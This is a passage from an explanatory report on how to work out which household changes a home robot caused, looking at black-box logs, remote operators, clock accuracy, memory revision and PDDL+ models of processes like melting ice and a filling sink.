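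Leaving out the requested positions is unfortunate, because a motor that meets resistance tends to lag behind its command, and that lag could reveal a collision on a robot with no touch sensors. The draft also has no standard field for force or motor effort, which would show a collision more directly. An accelerometer might still pick up the jolt, and a microphone the scrape of a chair leg on the floor.

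Timing is a bigger problem. Winfield and colleagues suggest recording motor and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds by default, and camera images every 10 seconds or less often. A base moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 60 cm between sensor readings, which is enough to get past the chair. If it pushes the chair for 10 cm, the contact lasts a third of a second, so a reading every 2 seconds would coincide with it about one time in six. Even with a flawless touch sensor on the base, d would therefore be only about 0.17, and a missing entry would lower the probability that the robot moved the chair from 50% to about 45%.

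This is easy to fix. The draft already has a category for events that happen at irregular times, such as a user telling the robot to halt, which the robot records when they occur. A maker could treat contacts the same way. The robot would check its touch sensors hundreds of times a second but write a record only when something touched them.

The log can also lose entries, because new records overwrite the oldest when the box is full. The draft's sample index describes a box with 400 records, and its sample timetable produces six routine records every 10 seconds. At that rate, 400 records last about 11 minutes, while a 30-minute task would need 1,080. When the robot finished the kitchen at 14:30, such a box would have lost everything from before about 14:19. The draft leaves capacity to the maker, and storage is cheap, so a home robot should be able to keep a whole afternoon of records. But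 a check ought to confirm that the log covers the entire task before treating a missing entry as evidence.

The draft has no field for the object layer, so it doesn't record that a particular mug went from the counter to the rack. An investigator would have to work that out from images up to 10 seconds apart. The draft also has no standard field for the robot's position in the room. An investigator could estimate a wheeled robot's path from its wheel angles, but wheels slip, and the error grows with distance. A manufacturer could record both in the fields the draft reserves for manufacturers, but another company's software might not be able to read them.

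These gaps are understandable, since Winfield and colleagues had accidents in mind. After an accident, people already know that something serious happened and roughly when, whereas a post-task check starts with nine changes, most of them trivial and none with a known time. The check also needs the log routinely, which conflicts slightly with the one-way design. Winfield and colleagues note that a robot that read its own box to answer questions about its behaviour would break the rule that the box stays passive. Running the check as separate software that reads a copy of the records and has no control over the robot's movements would probably avoid this.

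The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage to a record, but anyone able to edit the record could calculate a new checksum to match. The times in the log can also be wrong, and the draft provides for storing both the robot's clock time and the box's in case they differ.

### Who was driving?

Even when a home robot's log is perfect, "the robot did it" can be an incomplete answer in 2026, because a person may have done part of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, autonomous robots are not yet in commercial use for most household tasks, and companies that offer robots for these tasks anyway often rely on human help.

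AI and people share control of Tau's cleaning robots in San Francisco, for example. Remote technicians in VR goggles supervise the robot's AI and take over if it gets stuck, and Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that mostly humans direct where the robot vacuums. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of a reporter's experience of the service that autumn, describes how the robot makes beds and folds laundry by copying a human pilot's motions, which sensors transmit to it. But Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help.

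Koch's and Weinzierl's statements can both be true if a person chooses the area and the AI pushes the vacuum cleaner. Labeling the whole visit "autonomous" or "remote" would hide this division of work. If the vacuum cleaner hit a chair, Tau would want to know whether the technician had sent the robot into too narrow a gap or the AI had swung the hose too wide.

1X has a different arrangement for NEO. The company's announcement says the robot does chores from a list on a schedule, and owners can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that remote operation happens only at the owner's request and that the robot's ears light up blue during it. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* explains that owners can also put on a VR headset and demonstrate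 tasks themselves. So the software, a 1X employee or the owner could be controlling the robot when it moves something.

How much of this NEO does on its own is less certain. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal reporter's trial. A year later, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described an operator in a VR headset controlling NEO. As of May 2026, 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, so there has been little time to gather independent evidence from ordinary homes.

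If a remote operator steers the robot into a chair, the change list still counts the move as the robot's, because its body moved the chair. But the remedy is different from that for a software fault, which will probably recur in every home that has the same version. The operator may have been tired or had a poor view, since someone looking through cameras in the robot's head may not see a chair leg beside its base. Someone can also ask the operator what they remember.

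The log therefore needs to record the source of each command and the time of every handover between software and a person. Where a person controls the arms while software handles walking and balance, the log needs separate entries for the person and the software. People in the room can see from NEO's blue ear lights who is controlling it, but the lights help someone reading the log later only if the robot also records when they came on.

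The log should also record problems at the operator's end. During the Tau reporter's first cleaning, the robot stalled repeatedly, and Weinzierl said that heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A log made only inside the robot might show that it stopped for no apparent reason. On the second visit, the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. To prevent this from happening again, Tau would need to know who or what was controlling the robot's hand each time.

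*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes plans for a staged robot accident in a mock flat and lists the robot's mode of operation among the data a black box would probably record. The 2022 draft, which shares some authors with that paper, has no standard field for mode of operation in its operational records. Its optional "operator" field is in the one record that describes the robot as a whole. The example entry, "Bristol Robotics Lab", identifies the organization that runs the robot but not who was driving at 14:17.

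### Comparing images without the command

Often an AI model will read all these layers together, and it may wrongly assume that the robot completed every command in the log.

OmniAct has two defences against this. The model that plans the robot's next action is instructed to treat the log as a history of attempted commands, which may or may not have changed anything. If an object is still visible in its old place, the planner must treat the job as unfinished, and if the images contradict the command, it must rely on the images. The second defence is the separate model that compares images without receiving the command. It is instructed not to infer what should have happened, to mention objects that stayed where they were and to report when the images are ambiguous.

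Shi and colleagues ran their 20 trials, half of them failures, with each of four models in the comparing role. None of the models mistook a failure for a success, but each failed to recognize between one and four of the ten successes. If a post-task check made the same kind of error, its change list might omit a mug that the robot had moved.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that hiding the command helped. Shi and colleagues didn't run the same models with the command included, and models that knew the command might have done just as well. The test was also so small that a model that mistakes a quarter of failures for successes would still get ten out of ten right about 6% of the time. And it isn't clear how well the command was hidden. The models had to judge whether the expected result had come about, which requires some idea of what to expect, and an image of the arm reaching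 for a bottle gives a strong hint.

The case for hiding the command from a post-task check is therefore mostly one of principle.

Hiding the command and the log from the model that compares the scans helps prevent false blame as well as false reports of success. A model may be more likely to report that the chair moved if it is given a log showing that the base passed 3 cm from it, or that the mug arrived if it is given the command about the mug. If the model compares the scans and finalizes the change list before the check uses the log, these errors can't enter the list.

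The drawback of withholding the log is that the model has no guide to where to look, so it could overlook a small scratch on a cupboard that the arm worked beside for ten minutes. A second comparison could use the log to focus on where the robot had been. Its findings should stay separate from the original list, because a search that covers only the robot's path will find only changes near the robot.

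## What can the timing and order of events show?

The action log records when the robot did each thing, but a change list doesn't show when each change happened. Finding out when a change happened can rule out later actions as causes. If the oven display already read "off" at 14:15, the robot didn't switch the oven off while wiping the controls at 14:20. An earlier action might have caused the change, but so might anything else that happened before it.

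An action that came after a change can't have caused it, but an earlier action by the same robot might have. The robot may also have brushed the controls at 14:07, for example. The order of events also rules out the later action only as a cause of the change as listed. If the robot drove through the puddle at 14:25, after it had formed, that drive didn't cause the puddle but may have widened it.

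### Narrowing the gap between two scans

The scans alone show only that each change in the kitchen happened sometime between 13:58 and 14:32. Statisticians call this interval censoring. *CenTime* (2023) gives the example of a patient who is known to be alive at one time and dead at a later one, but whose exact time of death is unknown.

Each clear view of an object during the task shortens the interval. Suppose the robot's camera recorded the plant pot upright at 14:11 and on its side at 14:18. The pot fell during those seven minutes, so nothing the robot did after 14:18 could have caused the fall. Something it did before 14:11 could have caused it only if the effect was delayed, for example because the robot had left the pot leaning.

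*Khronos* (Schmid, Abate and colleagues, 2024) automates this reasoning for a robot that maps a building while things in it move. It places an object's disappearance between the last view of the object and the first view of the empty spot. If every moment in between is equally likely, the midpoint is the best single guess, which would be 14:14:30 for the pot. A post-task check should keep both ends of the interval, since the midpoint can easily fall before a robot's action when the object disappeared after it, or the reverse.

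Occlusion, when something blocks the camera's view, makes the interval longer. Khronos checks each line of sight from the camera to the background. If the line passed through the object's old place and reached a surface well behind it, the object was gone. If the line stopped short of that place, something was in the way, and the view doesn't show whether the object was still there. So if a cereal box hid the pot from 14:04 to 14:27, the interval is at least 23 minutes long, however many frames the camera took.

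Khronos's settings suit furniture better than crockery. When the background is within 30 cm of an object's old place, Khronos counts the view as evidence that the object is still there. A missing mug that had stood 20 cm in front of the wall tiles could therefore count as present. Khronos was tested in a simulated apartment with six lasting changes. Given the robot's exact position and correct object labels, it found 69.1% of the changes, averaged over the run, but only 31.3% of those it reported were real. When the robot had to estimate its position, the figures fell to 62.9% and 21.3%.

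Failing to see an object once doesn't prove that it has moved. *PreSIST* (2026) models how long an object stays put as a survival time, and allows for a detector that sometimes misses objects and sometimes reports objects that aren't there. Suppose a mug has a 90% chance of still being on the counter, and the detector misses a mug that is there one time in ten and reports a mug that isn't there one time in twenty. One "absent" reading lowers the chance that the mug is still there to about 49%. A second lowers it to about 9% if the detector's errors are independent, which they won't be if the camera has the same bad angle both times.

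Some robot memories also fill gaps with assumptions. *LT-Mem* (Lee, Ju and Kim, 2026) keeps a log of when each object moved, appeared or disappeared, but dates these events only by session, meaning one complete mapping run. When an object is out of sight, the system may keep the object's previous state. That is sensible for a robot looking for a chair, but a check that treated such an entry as a sighting could report that the pot was upright at 14:20 when nobody had seen it since 14:04.

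A robot that stores images at fixed intervals can miss a short event. Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, store a short clip whenever the video differs sharply from a prediction based on the preceding frames. This keeps 1.7% of all frames, or about 1.3 clips a minute. When a language model answered questions about seven long robot recordings, its average error on times was 1.51 minutes with these clips, compared with 1.94 minutes when the same amount of storage held clips taken at fixed intervals. An error of a minute and a half is too large for some of the questions below, so the time stored with the clip would be a better source than a model's answer.

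### Dating the running tap

Some changes carry their own clock. The water in the sink has been collecting since the tap opened, so its volume shows roughly how long ago that was. At 14:32 the sink holds 9 litres, and the tap delivers 0.5 litres a minute:

start = 14:32 − (9 ÷ 0.5) minutes = 14:14

If the flow could be 20% higher or lower, the water took between 15 and 22.5 minutes to collect, and the tap opened between 14:09:30 and 14:17. According to its log, the robot was at the sink from 14:05 to 14:08, so it left 90 seconds before the earliest possible opening. Motion sensor data indicate that the resident was there from 14:13 to 14:15, which is within the range. The resident is therefore the more likely cause, although the data don't show that they turned on the tap.

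The calculation assumes that the sink was empty at first, that the plug was in and watertight, and that the flow was steady. Any of these could be wrong:

- If the sink already held 2 litres, the estimate moves to 14:18. The before scan can confirm that the sink was empty at 13:58, but the robot may have tipped out a bowl of water since.
- If an eighth of a litre leaks past the plug every minute, the estimate moves back to 14:08, when the robot was still there.
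- If the robot left the tap dribbling at 0.1 litres a minute at 14:08 and the resident opened it fully at 14:14, the sink would hold 9.6 litres. That is too close to 9 for this method to notice the robot's part.

If the robot turned on the tap at 14:06 with the plug out, and the resident put the plug in at 14:14, the sink would also hold 9 litres at 14:32. The calculation gives the time when water began to collect, which in this case is when the plug went in, not when the tap was turned on. Both the robot and the resident would have contributed to the full sink.

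The most useful improvement is to measure the flow. Someone could hold a measuring jug under the tap for half a minute before closing it. If that gives the flow to within 5%, the range of possible opening times shrinks to about 14:13 to 14:15, and the robot's margin grows from 90 seconds to five minutes. The measurement has to happen before the water reaches the overflow hole. After that the level stops rising, and the volume gives only the latest time the tap could have opened.

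### How far apart are the clocks?

The 90-second margin is the difference between the time of the water reading and the time the robot left the sink. If the robot's clock recorded both times, its being two minutes slow doesn't affect the margin, because both times are off by the same amount. The margin could be wrong if the times came from two different clocks, for example if a camera on the kitchen wall took the 14:32 reading.

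If the robot's clock and the camera's differ by one minute, the robot still left at least 30 seconds before the tap opened, so the check can rule out the robot. If they differ by two minutes, the robot could have been at the sink until 14:10 by the camera's clock, which is inside the range. The resident is harder to rule out, because the motion sensor's time would have to be off by more than four minutes before the resident's visit fell outside the range.

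Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how security software detects intruders on computers, give the general rule. One can be certain of the order of two events only if their timestamps differ by more than the error bounds of the two clocks added together:

|t₁ − t₂| > ε₁ + ε₂

The two clocks' errors can add up, so the 90-second margin is enough if each clock is accurate to 30 seconds (60 seconds in total), but not if each is accurate only to a minute (120 seconds in total).

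Most connected devices can keep much more accurate time than this. They set their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Red Hat's *Understanding NTP* describes errors of tens of milliseconds as normal over the internet, with 1 millisecond possible on a local network. Matter, a standard for smart-home devices, sorts clocks into classes, listed in the documentation for the software library matter.js. The three best are accurate to within 10 microseconds, 50 milliseconds and 5 seconds. A fourth is for clocks that have drifted by more than 5 seconds since they were last correct, and a fifth is for clocks with no current synchronisation. A check could use a device's class to set ε, and only the last two classes would put the verdict on the tap in doubt.

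An uncorrected clock drifts. According to *Clock Quality*, a page on the NTP project's website, an error of 12 parts per million adds up to about a second a day, and 500 parts per million to 43 seconds a day. At the lower rate, a clock would use up the 90-second margin in about three months, and at the higher rate in about two days. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes robots that synchronised their clocks only at start-up, because later adjustments upset their position estimates. A home robot with the same design could be half a minute out after a month without a restart, even at the lower drift rate.

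A device's clock can still be wrong even if it has access to a time server. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% had clocks within 10 seconds of a reference clock.

An accurate clock can still give an event the wrong time if the timestamp is added late. *Real-time Load Prediction with High Velocity Smart Home Data Stream* (2017) uses recordings from six households in which the home's gateway timestamped each reading when it arrived, not when the sensor took it. If a motion sensor's message is delayed, the resident appears to reach the sink later than they did. Camera timestamps can also be wrong. *Physics-informed Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamics in Real Physical Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which two cameras' timestamps ended up 6 seconds apart. That difference wouldn't matter for the tap, but it could reverse the order in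 which a robot's elbow and a cat's paw appear to reach the same glass.

A household can measure the differences between its devices' clocks. *Hoi!* (2025), a dataset of people handling doors and drawers, showed every camera a QR code containing the current time and compared it with the time each camera recorded. A robot with a screen could do this on its rounds. To check a motion sensor, the robot could drive past it and compare the sensor's timestamp with its own log. The difference would include any delay in the message as well as the clock error.

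### Whoever touched it last

Without reliable timestamps, blaming whoever touched an object last works for objects that move only when something pushes them and stay where they end up. For example, if a knife is on the table, whoever last moved it put it there.

The rule fails when the effect comes later than the action. Suppose the robot had returned to the sink at 14:25 to rinse a cloth under the running tap. It would be the last to have used the tap, but seven minutes of water at 0.5 litres a minute would account for only 3.5 of the 9 litres. The oven may be a similar case. If a resident set its timer at 13:30 and the robot wiped the door a minute before the timer ran out, the robot touched the oven last but did not switch it off. To handle such cases, a check needs a model of how long the process takes.

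Security researchers have the same difficulty with computers. Heinzl and Nissl call timestamps a weak proxy for causality even within one machine, because background tasks and slow responses from users put time between causes and their effects.

The records are also biased, because the robot logs many of its own contacts while residents and cats log none. The last touch on record will therefore usually be the robot's, and a check that applies the rule to the action log would wrongly blame the robot for much of what people did after it had moved on.

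### When someone else does the robot's work

Sometimes a person changes the things a robot is working on. *RoboRAM* (Wang, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone undoes a step the robot has finished, or completes a step it was about to do. Robots trained on demonstrations in which nobody else was present tend to carry on as if nothing had happened.

The RoboRAM system keeps a timeline of the steps it has observed, followed by the steps it predicts. Each time the robot decides what to do next, it compares the position of every visible task object with the position forecast at the previous decision. If any object is further off than the largest forecast error in the demonstrations, the system may revise its memory. A second component then looks for the point on the timeline that matches the scene, and the robot goes back or skips ahead to it. If nothing matches, perhaps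 because a hand is still moving the object, the system sets the memory aside until the scene makes sense again.

Wang and colleagues tried this with a real robot arm on six tabletop tasks, such as putting a lime in a basket, brushing the plate it lay on and putting the plate in a rack. A person intervened by hand, and each method had 20 trials per task in each condition. They compared RoboRAM with a policy without memory, three that remember past images in different ways, and RoboRAM's model without the ability to revise its memory.

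| Method | No intervention | Person undoes a step | Person completes a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboRAM | 97.5% | 85.0% | 71.7% |
| Same model, no revision | 98.3% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Best result among the other four | 76.7% | 2.5% | 15.0% |

Since the first two methods differ only in whether they revise their memory, the revision must account for nearly all of the gain. The system also seems fairly reliable at noticing changes in simulation. On five simulated tasks, 98.6% of the first jumps along the timeline landed on a point that matched the altered scene, and in two tasks where Wang and colleagues checked for false alarms, the system never revised its memory without an intervention. It did worse on a second simulated benchmark, where objects went into drawers and microwaves, recovering from only 32.5% of undone steps, although no comparison method exceeded 7.5%.

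The success rates exclude what Wang and colleagues call ghost actions, in which the robot closes its gripper on nothing where an object used to be. In one set of simulated tasks, a comparison method called SimpleMemVLA finished 94.0% of the episodes in which another agent had completed a step, but only 4.4% without a ghost action. After a ghost action, the log contains a command to move the block and a matching arm movement, and the after scan shows the block in the right place, so a check could easily credit the robot with a move that a person made. The mistake would show up in the contact layer as an empty gripper, or in a frame showing the block already in place before the robot reached for it.

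RoboRAM could help show when a person moved an object. The real robot made a new decision every eight movements, or 0.8 seconds, so a record of when an object first left its forecast position would often narrow the time to a few seconds. The system forecasts positions only for the task objects it tracks, so this wouldn't work for something like a plant pot on the windowsill.

But the system doesn't identify who made the change. It responds when an object is far enough from its forecast position, which could also happen if a block slid off a mat or the robot's own wrist knocked it. Every deliberate change in the tests came from a person or a simulated hand, so the tests didn't require the system to tell sources apart. The robot didn't need that information either, because its next step is the same whoever put the lime back on the plate.

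The revised memory would even mislead a post-task check. When a person completes a step, RoboRAM adds that step to its memory as the demonstrations would record it, so the robot doesn't repeat it. When a person undoes a step, the system deletes the later entries, including records of the robot's own work. A robot that revises its memory this way therefore needs a separate action log that it never rewrites.

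## How can a robot recognise changes that happen by themselves?

Some items on a change list have no matching action because they happened by themselves. For example, ice can melt while the robot is loading the dishwasher, and an oven can turn itself off while the resident is in another room. A check that looks only for the action behind each change will pick the wrong action or invent one. To avoid this, the check needs a model of kitchen processes that includes what starts each one, how fast it runs and what ends it.

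### Actions, processes and events

People who write planning software for robots met this difficulty long ago. Such software works from a description of the world, often written in one of a family of languages called PDDL. In the simplest versions, the description contains a state and a list of actions, each with preconditions and immediate effects, and only these actions can change the state. If the counter goes from dry to wet, some action must have wet it, and if the robot is the only agent in the description, the robot must have done it.

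A later version, PDDL2.1, allows actions to take time and quantities to change gradually while they last. But all change still happens inside the robot's own actions, as Fox and Long (2011), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, point out. Their extension, PDDL+, separates three things:

- An action is something the robot chooses to do, such as taking an ice pack out.
- A process changes a quantity continuously for as long as its conditions hold, such as ice melting while the pack lies in a warm room.
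- An event happens at an instant, as soon as its conditions hold, such as water running over the edge of the counter once the puddle gets there.

An action or event starts a process, and another action or event stops it. This structure can account for the puddle even if nobody acted at the moment it formed. The robot only moved the pack, and the puddle formed as the pack melted.

Fox and Long's main example is a planetary lander that runs its instruments from a battery while solar panels recharge it. They show a plan that contains only two activities in PDDL+ but needs 28 more actions in PDDL2.1, because the planner has to treat every stretch of charging and discharging as a chosen action.

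A PDDL+ plan lists only actions, so one has to run the model forward to find out which processes and events follow from them. An action log would similarly record when the robot took out the ice pack but not the ice melting. Two scans can also miss what happens between them. The lander's battery starts at 45% of full charge, falls to about 20% nearly three hours after dawn and then recovers, so readings at the start and end of the plan would both look safe. Likewise, a sink could overflow and drain between two scans, leaving only a wet floor.

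PDDL+ is still in use. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) takes it as the language for its planning problems.

### Learning how a kitchen behaves

Normally a person writes a PDDL+ model by hand. In *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot instead learned the processes in its model from experience. The table shows two of the processes it learned in a task with a tap and a jug.

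| Part of the process | The jug fills | Water spills |
|---|---|---|
| Start conditions, which must become true to set it off | The tap is on and the jug is under it | The tap is on, no jug is under it and nothing has spilled yet |
| Lasting conditions, which must stay true until the effect | The same | The same |
| Effect | The jug is full | Water has spilled |
| Strength | 1.28 | −0.003 |
| Delay, in simulation steps | About 33, give or take 7 | About 1, give or take 1 |

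If someone takes the jug away after 20 steps, the lasting conditions fail and the jug never becomes full. The model cannot represent a half-full jug, because each fact in it is either true or false.

When a process's effect is due, its strength, W, multiplies the odds of the change by e^W. This factor is about 3.6 for the filling jug but almost exactly 1 for the spill, so the spill rule barely changes the odds of a spill. The rule's strength and delay are both very close to their values at the start of training, so the robot apparently learned the conditions under which water spills but almost nothing about how likely a spill is or how soon it comes. This does little harm in planning, because the planner ignores the strength and applies every effect once its delay is up. Weighing a spill against another explanation would require a better estimate of the strength.

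The robot starts with its own skills, such as picking up a jug, and one or two demonstrations. It then practises, and after each round it learns processes in five steps:

1. Split the recordings at every point where a fact about the scene changed.
2. Discard the changes that the robot's own known actions explain.
3. Group the remaining changes by effect.
4. For each group, collect the facts that were true every time before the effect came about.
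5. Ask a language model which of those facts are plausible conditions, and keep the set that best balances fit to the recordings against simplicity.

The second step resembles using the action log to remove expected changes from a change list. In the simulations nobody else moved anything, so any change that the robot's actions didn't explain had to come from a process. In a home, the unexplained changes would also include those made by residents and pets, and a robot that learned this way might conclude that mugs move to the sink by themselves.

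Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments. In Coffee, the robot fills cups from a coffee machine. In Grow, it waters each plant from a jug of the matching colour, and in Boil, it fills and heats jugs without spilling. In Domino, it arranges dominoes to topple a target, and in Fan, it blows a ball through a maze. They trained the robot on one or two tasks per environment and tested it on 50 others, most of which had more objects or harder goals. They repeated everything five times.

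| Environment | Learned processes | Hand-written processes | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Grow | 93.3% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Boil | 92.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Domino | 98.7% | 97.3% | 62.0% |
| Fan | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0% |

The 62% in Domino is less impressive than it looks, because some targets there are too heavy to topple and the robot gets credit for recognising that the task is impossible. A robot that knows nothing about falling dominoes will call most tasks impossible, and so will get credit for some of them.

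Other methods did worse overall, including a reinforcement-learning system given 1,000 training tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was asked to choose the robot's actions, also did worse overall. It did well in Coffee after seeing the demonstrations but much less well where it had to discover new rules. Like the older planning languages, VisualPredicator can describe change only as the result of the robot's own skills, so it wrongly tried to attribute processes such as the jug filling to the robot's skill of doing nothing.

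Timing turned out to matter a great deal. When Liang and colleagues gave every hand-written process the same delay, success fell to nearly zero.

These results show that a robot can learn a few processes from very little experience, but in a much easier setting than a home. The simulator supplied each object's features, so the robot didn't have to work them out from images. The tests measured whether the robot finished its tasks, not whether it could explain a change afterwards.

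One failure is relevant to explaining changes. The robot never learned that water also spills when the jug under the tap is already full, which accounts for some of the points it lost in Boil. The method assumes that at most one process causes each effect. Liang and colleagues accept this to keep the search manageable, and suggest that more detailed facts can compensate. The assumption is plainly false for puddles, which can come from melting ice, a dripping pipe or an overfilled vase, so a robot that knew only about melting ice would attribute every puddle to it.

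### Who started it?

The "exo" in ExoPredicator stands for "exogenous", which Liang and colleagues use more broadly than it is used in "exogenous event". They call a process exogenous if it runs without the robot's continued effort, even if the robot started it. For example, a kettle filling under a running tap counts as exogenous whether the robot or somebody else put it there, so calling a process exogenous doesn't rule out that the robot caused it.

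A check therefore has to ask two questions about a change of this kind:

1. Does a known process explain the change, including its size and its timing?
2. Who or what made the conditions for that process true?

If the check stopped after the first question, it would wrongly clear the robot of every delayed effect.

The second question is harder when several actions affected the same process. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) gives a formal rule for picking one of them as the primary cause. The rule is to find the period in which the effect came about, identify the conditions driving the process then, and pick the action that brought about those conditions.

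Their example is a nuclear power plant. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, the cooling system fails at 15, someone measures the radiation at 20, and someone repairs the pipe at 26. The core starts at −50 degrees. It warms by 35 degrees a second with the ruptured pipe alone and by 100 with both faults, so it passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The primary cause is the cooling failure, because it created the combination of faults that was heating the core at that moment. Treating the last action before the core passed 1,000 degrees as the cause would wrongly identify the radiation measurement, which had no influence on the temperature.

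The ruptured pipe isn't the primary cause, but it is a contributing cause because it passes the but-for test. With the cooling failure alone, the core would have warmed by 55 degrees a second and reached only 555 degrees by the 26th second. A household check that reported only primary causes would leave out causes like the rupture. If a resident turns on a tap over a jug and the robot takes the jug away, the robot is the primary cause of the wet counter, but the check should also report that the resident turned on the tap.

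Khan and colleagues also prove that some effects have no primary cause in the record. If the conditions for a process already held when the record began and continued to hold until the effect occurred, no recorded action started the process. For example, if the record for a post-task check begins with the before scan at 13:58, the check should list such a change as "already under way at 13:58" rather than attribute it to a later action.

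### The puddle

Suppose that the robot took an ice pack out of an icebox at 14:00 and left it on the counter, and that the pack isn't watertight. The ice was already at 0 °C, so all the heat that reached it went into melting. Let the heat inflow P be 20 watts, which is an assumption about a pack of that size in a warm kitchen. Melting a kilogram of ice takes L = 334 kJ. After t = 32 minutes, or 1,920 seconds, the melted mass is

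m = P × t ÷ L = 20 × 1,920 ÷ 334,000 ≈ 0.115 kg

That is about 115 ml of water. The running tap example used the same kind of calculation to work out the start time from the amount of water in the sink, but here the start time is known and the amount has to be predicted.

If the after scan shows a puddle of roughly 100 ml around the pack, melting explains it, so the answer to the first question is yes. We can answer the second from the log, which records that the robot took the pack out. The puddle is therefore a side effect of the robot's work, even though the robot was at the dishwasher while most of the puddle formed. The never-acted baseline gives the same result, since the pack would have stayed in the icebox if the robot had done nothing.

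If the puddle holds half a litre, melting can't explain all of it. The 20-watt figure could be wrong, but even 40 watts would have melted only 230 ml, and half a litre would take about 87 watts. The check should split the item into about 115 ml from the ice, which is still the robot's doing, and 385 ml that needs another explanation, such as a leaking pipe or a knocked-over jug. The robot may also have knocked over the jug, so the check shouldn't assume that something else caused the extra water.

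A second scan at 14:42 would help the robot tell where the water came from. At 20 watts the pack releases about 3.6 ml a minute, so if it is the source, the scan should show another 36 ml. Water from a jug that someone knocked over would have stopped spreading by then, and a burst pipe would have added far more.

### The oven

The oven also changed without anyone touching it at that moment. A resident had set its timer at 13:30 for 45 minutes, and the before scan at 13:58 shows 17 minutes left, so the timer ends at 14:15. PDDL+ can represent this with a timed initial literal, which is a fact scheduled to change at a set time. The change needs no further action, and the robot can predict it before starting work.

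If a camera frame shows the oven still counting down at 14:14 and off at 14:15, the timer explains the change. The resident started the timer before the record began, and the robot wasn't involved, even though it wiped the door. If the oven was already off at 14:08, the timer doesn't explain it, because seven minutes were left. The likely cause is then the robot's brush against the controls at 14:07. A check that only confirmed there was a timer, without comparing the times, could wrongly attribute this change to the timer.

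### Changes still under way at the after scan

Three of the nine items in the kitchen were still in progress at 14:32: the filling sink, the melting ice and the lit burner. Most of the harm from the burner and the sink had not happened yet. The sink held 9 litres and was filling at half a litre a minute, so it would reach 15 litres by 14:44. If it can hold no more than that and has no working overflow drain, the floor would get wet. A one-kilogram ice pack would keep melting until about 18:40 and leave up to a litre of water.

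Some robot safety benchmarks already account for changes that happen by themselves. *CAPSafe* (2026) classifies leaving a microwave on as a "post-execution" hazard and tests for it only in whole plans, because switching on a microwave is dangerous only if it is never switched off. In *HomeLoop*, the simulated house with the ambiguous smoke alarm, ElMallah and colleagues continue simulating a heating pan and a water leak after the robot declares that it has finished. The pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm unless someone turns off the stove in time. A robot that stops at 160 seconds with the burner still on fails the task ten seconds later, even though there was no fire when it stopped.

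The pan also shows why a straight line is often the wrong forecast. ElMallah and colleagues model its temperature as

T(t) = T_final − (T_final − T_start) × e^(−t/250)

where t is in seconds. The pan covers about 63% of the distance to its final temperature in the first 250 seconds and then slows down. A check that measured the early rise and extended it would predict the fire too soon. Their burst hose is simpler, because it adds 40 litres a minute for as long as the water main is open.

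For each unfinished item, a change list should therefore include a forecast as well as the current state. "Burner on, empty pan on top, started at about 14:25" is more useful than "burner on". The list can also attribute harm that hasn't happened yet, because it is already possible to establish whether the robot started the process. If the robot lit the burner, it will be a cause of any fire that follows.

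### Where the sums go wrong

The puddle calculation depends heavily on the starting temperature of the ice. A one-kilogram pack straight from a freezer at −18 °C would need about 38 kJ to reach 0 °C. That is nearly all the heat that 20 watts delivers in 32 minutes, so if the pack warmed evenly there would be hardly any puddle at 14:32. A check that assumed the ice started at 0 °C would predict 115 ml of meltwater, and would wrongly attribute a small leak of that size to the ice. The before scan does not show the temperature of something inside an icebox. A sealed pack would leave only a few millilitres of condensation.

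Appearance can be a poor guide to how far a process has gone. *Diagnosing Under-Development of Irreversible Processes in Video Generation* (2026) uses images to measure progress in artificial sequences of 16 processes, including rusting, rotting and ice cream melting. The measure tracked all of them well except a melting candle, which looks almost the same until it suddenly collapses.

Hidden processes are a worse problem, because a good fit doesn't rule them out. A dishwasher hose that has dripped 3.6 ml a minute since 14:00 would produce the same puddle as the ice, at the same rate, so the robot couldn't use the second scan at 14:42 to tell which was the source. It would learn more by lifting the pack and looking at where the water comes from than by refining the formula.

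Several processes can also affect the same quantity. In PDDL+ their effects add up, so a pan of water on two burners heats at the sum of their rates. Suppose a resident left the ice pack out at 13:40, and at 14:05 the robot moved it next to the warm oven, which doubled the heat inflow to 40 watts. By 14:32 about 284 ml has melted, compared with 187 ml if the robot had left it alone. Under Khan and colleagues' rule, the resident is the primary cause of "there is at least 50 ml of water", which was true by 13:54, and the robot is the primary cause of "there is at least 200 ml", which became true at about 14:20. Both answers are correct, but it would be more informative to report that the resident's action led to the puddle and the robot's made it about 50% larger than to report only one of them.

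### Asking a vision-language model

Recent tests suggest that vision-language models, AI models that handle both images and text, are weak at identifying what would have changed by itself between scans. If they were better at this, developers could show them the scans instead of writing a formula for everything in a kitchen that can melt, drain or boil.

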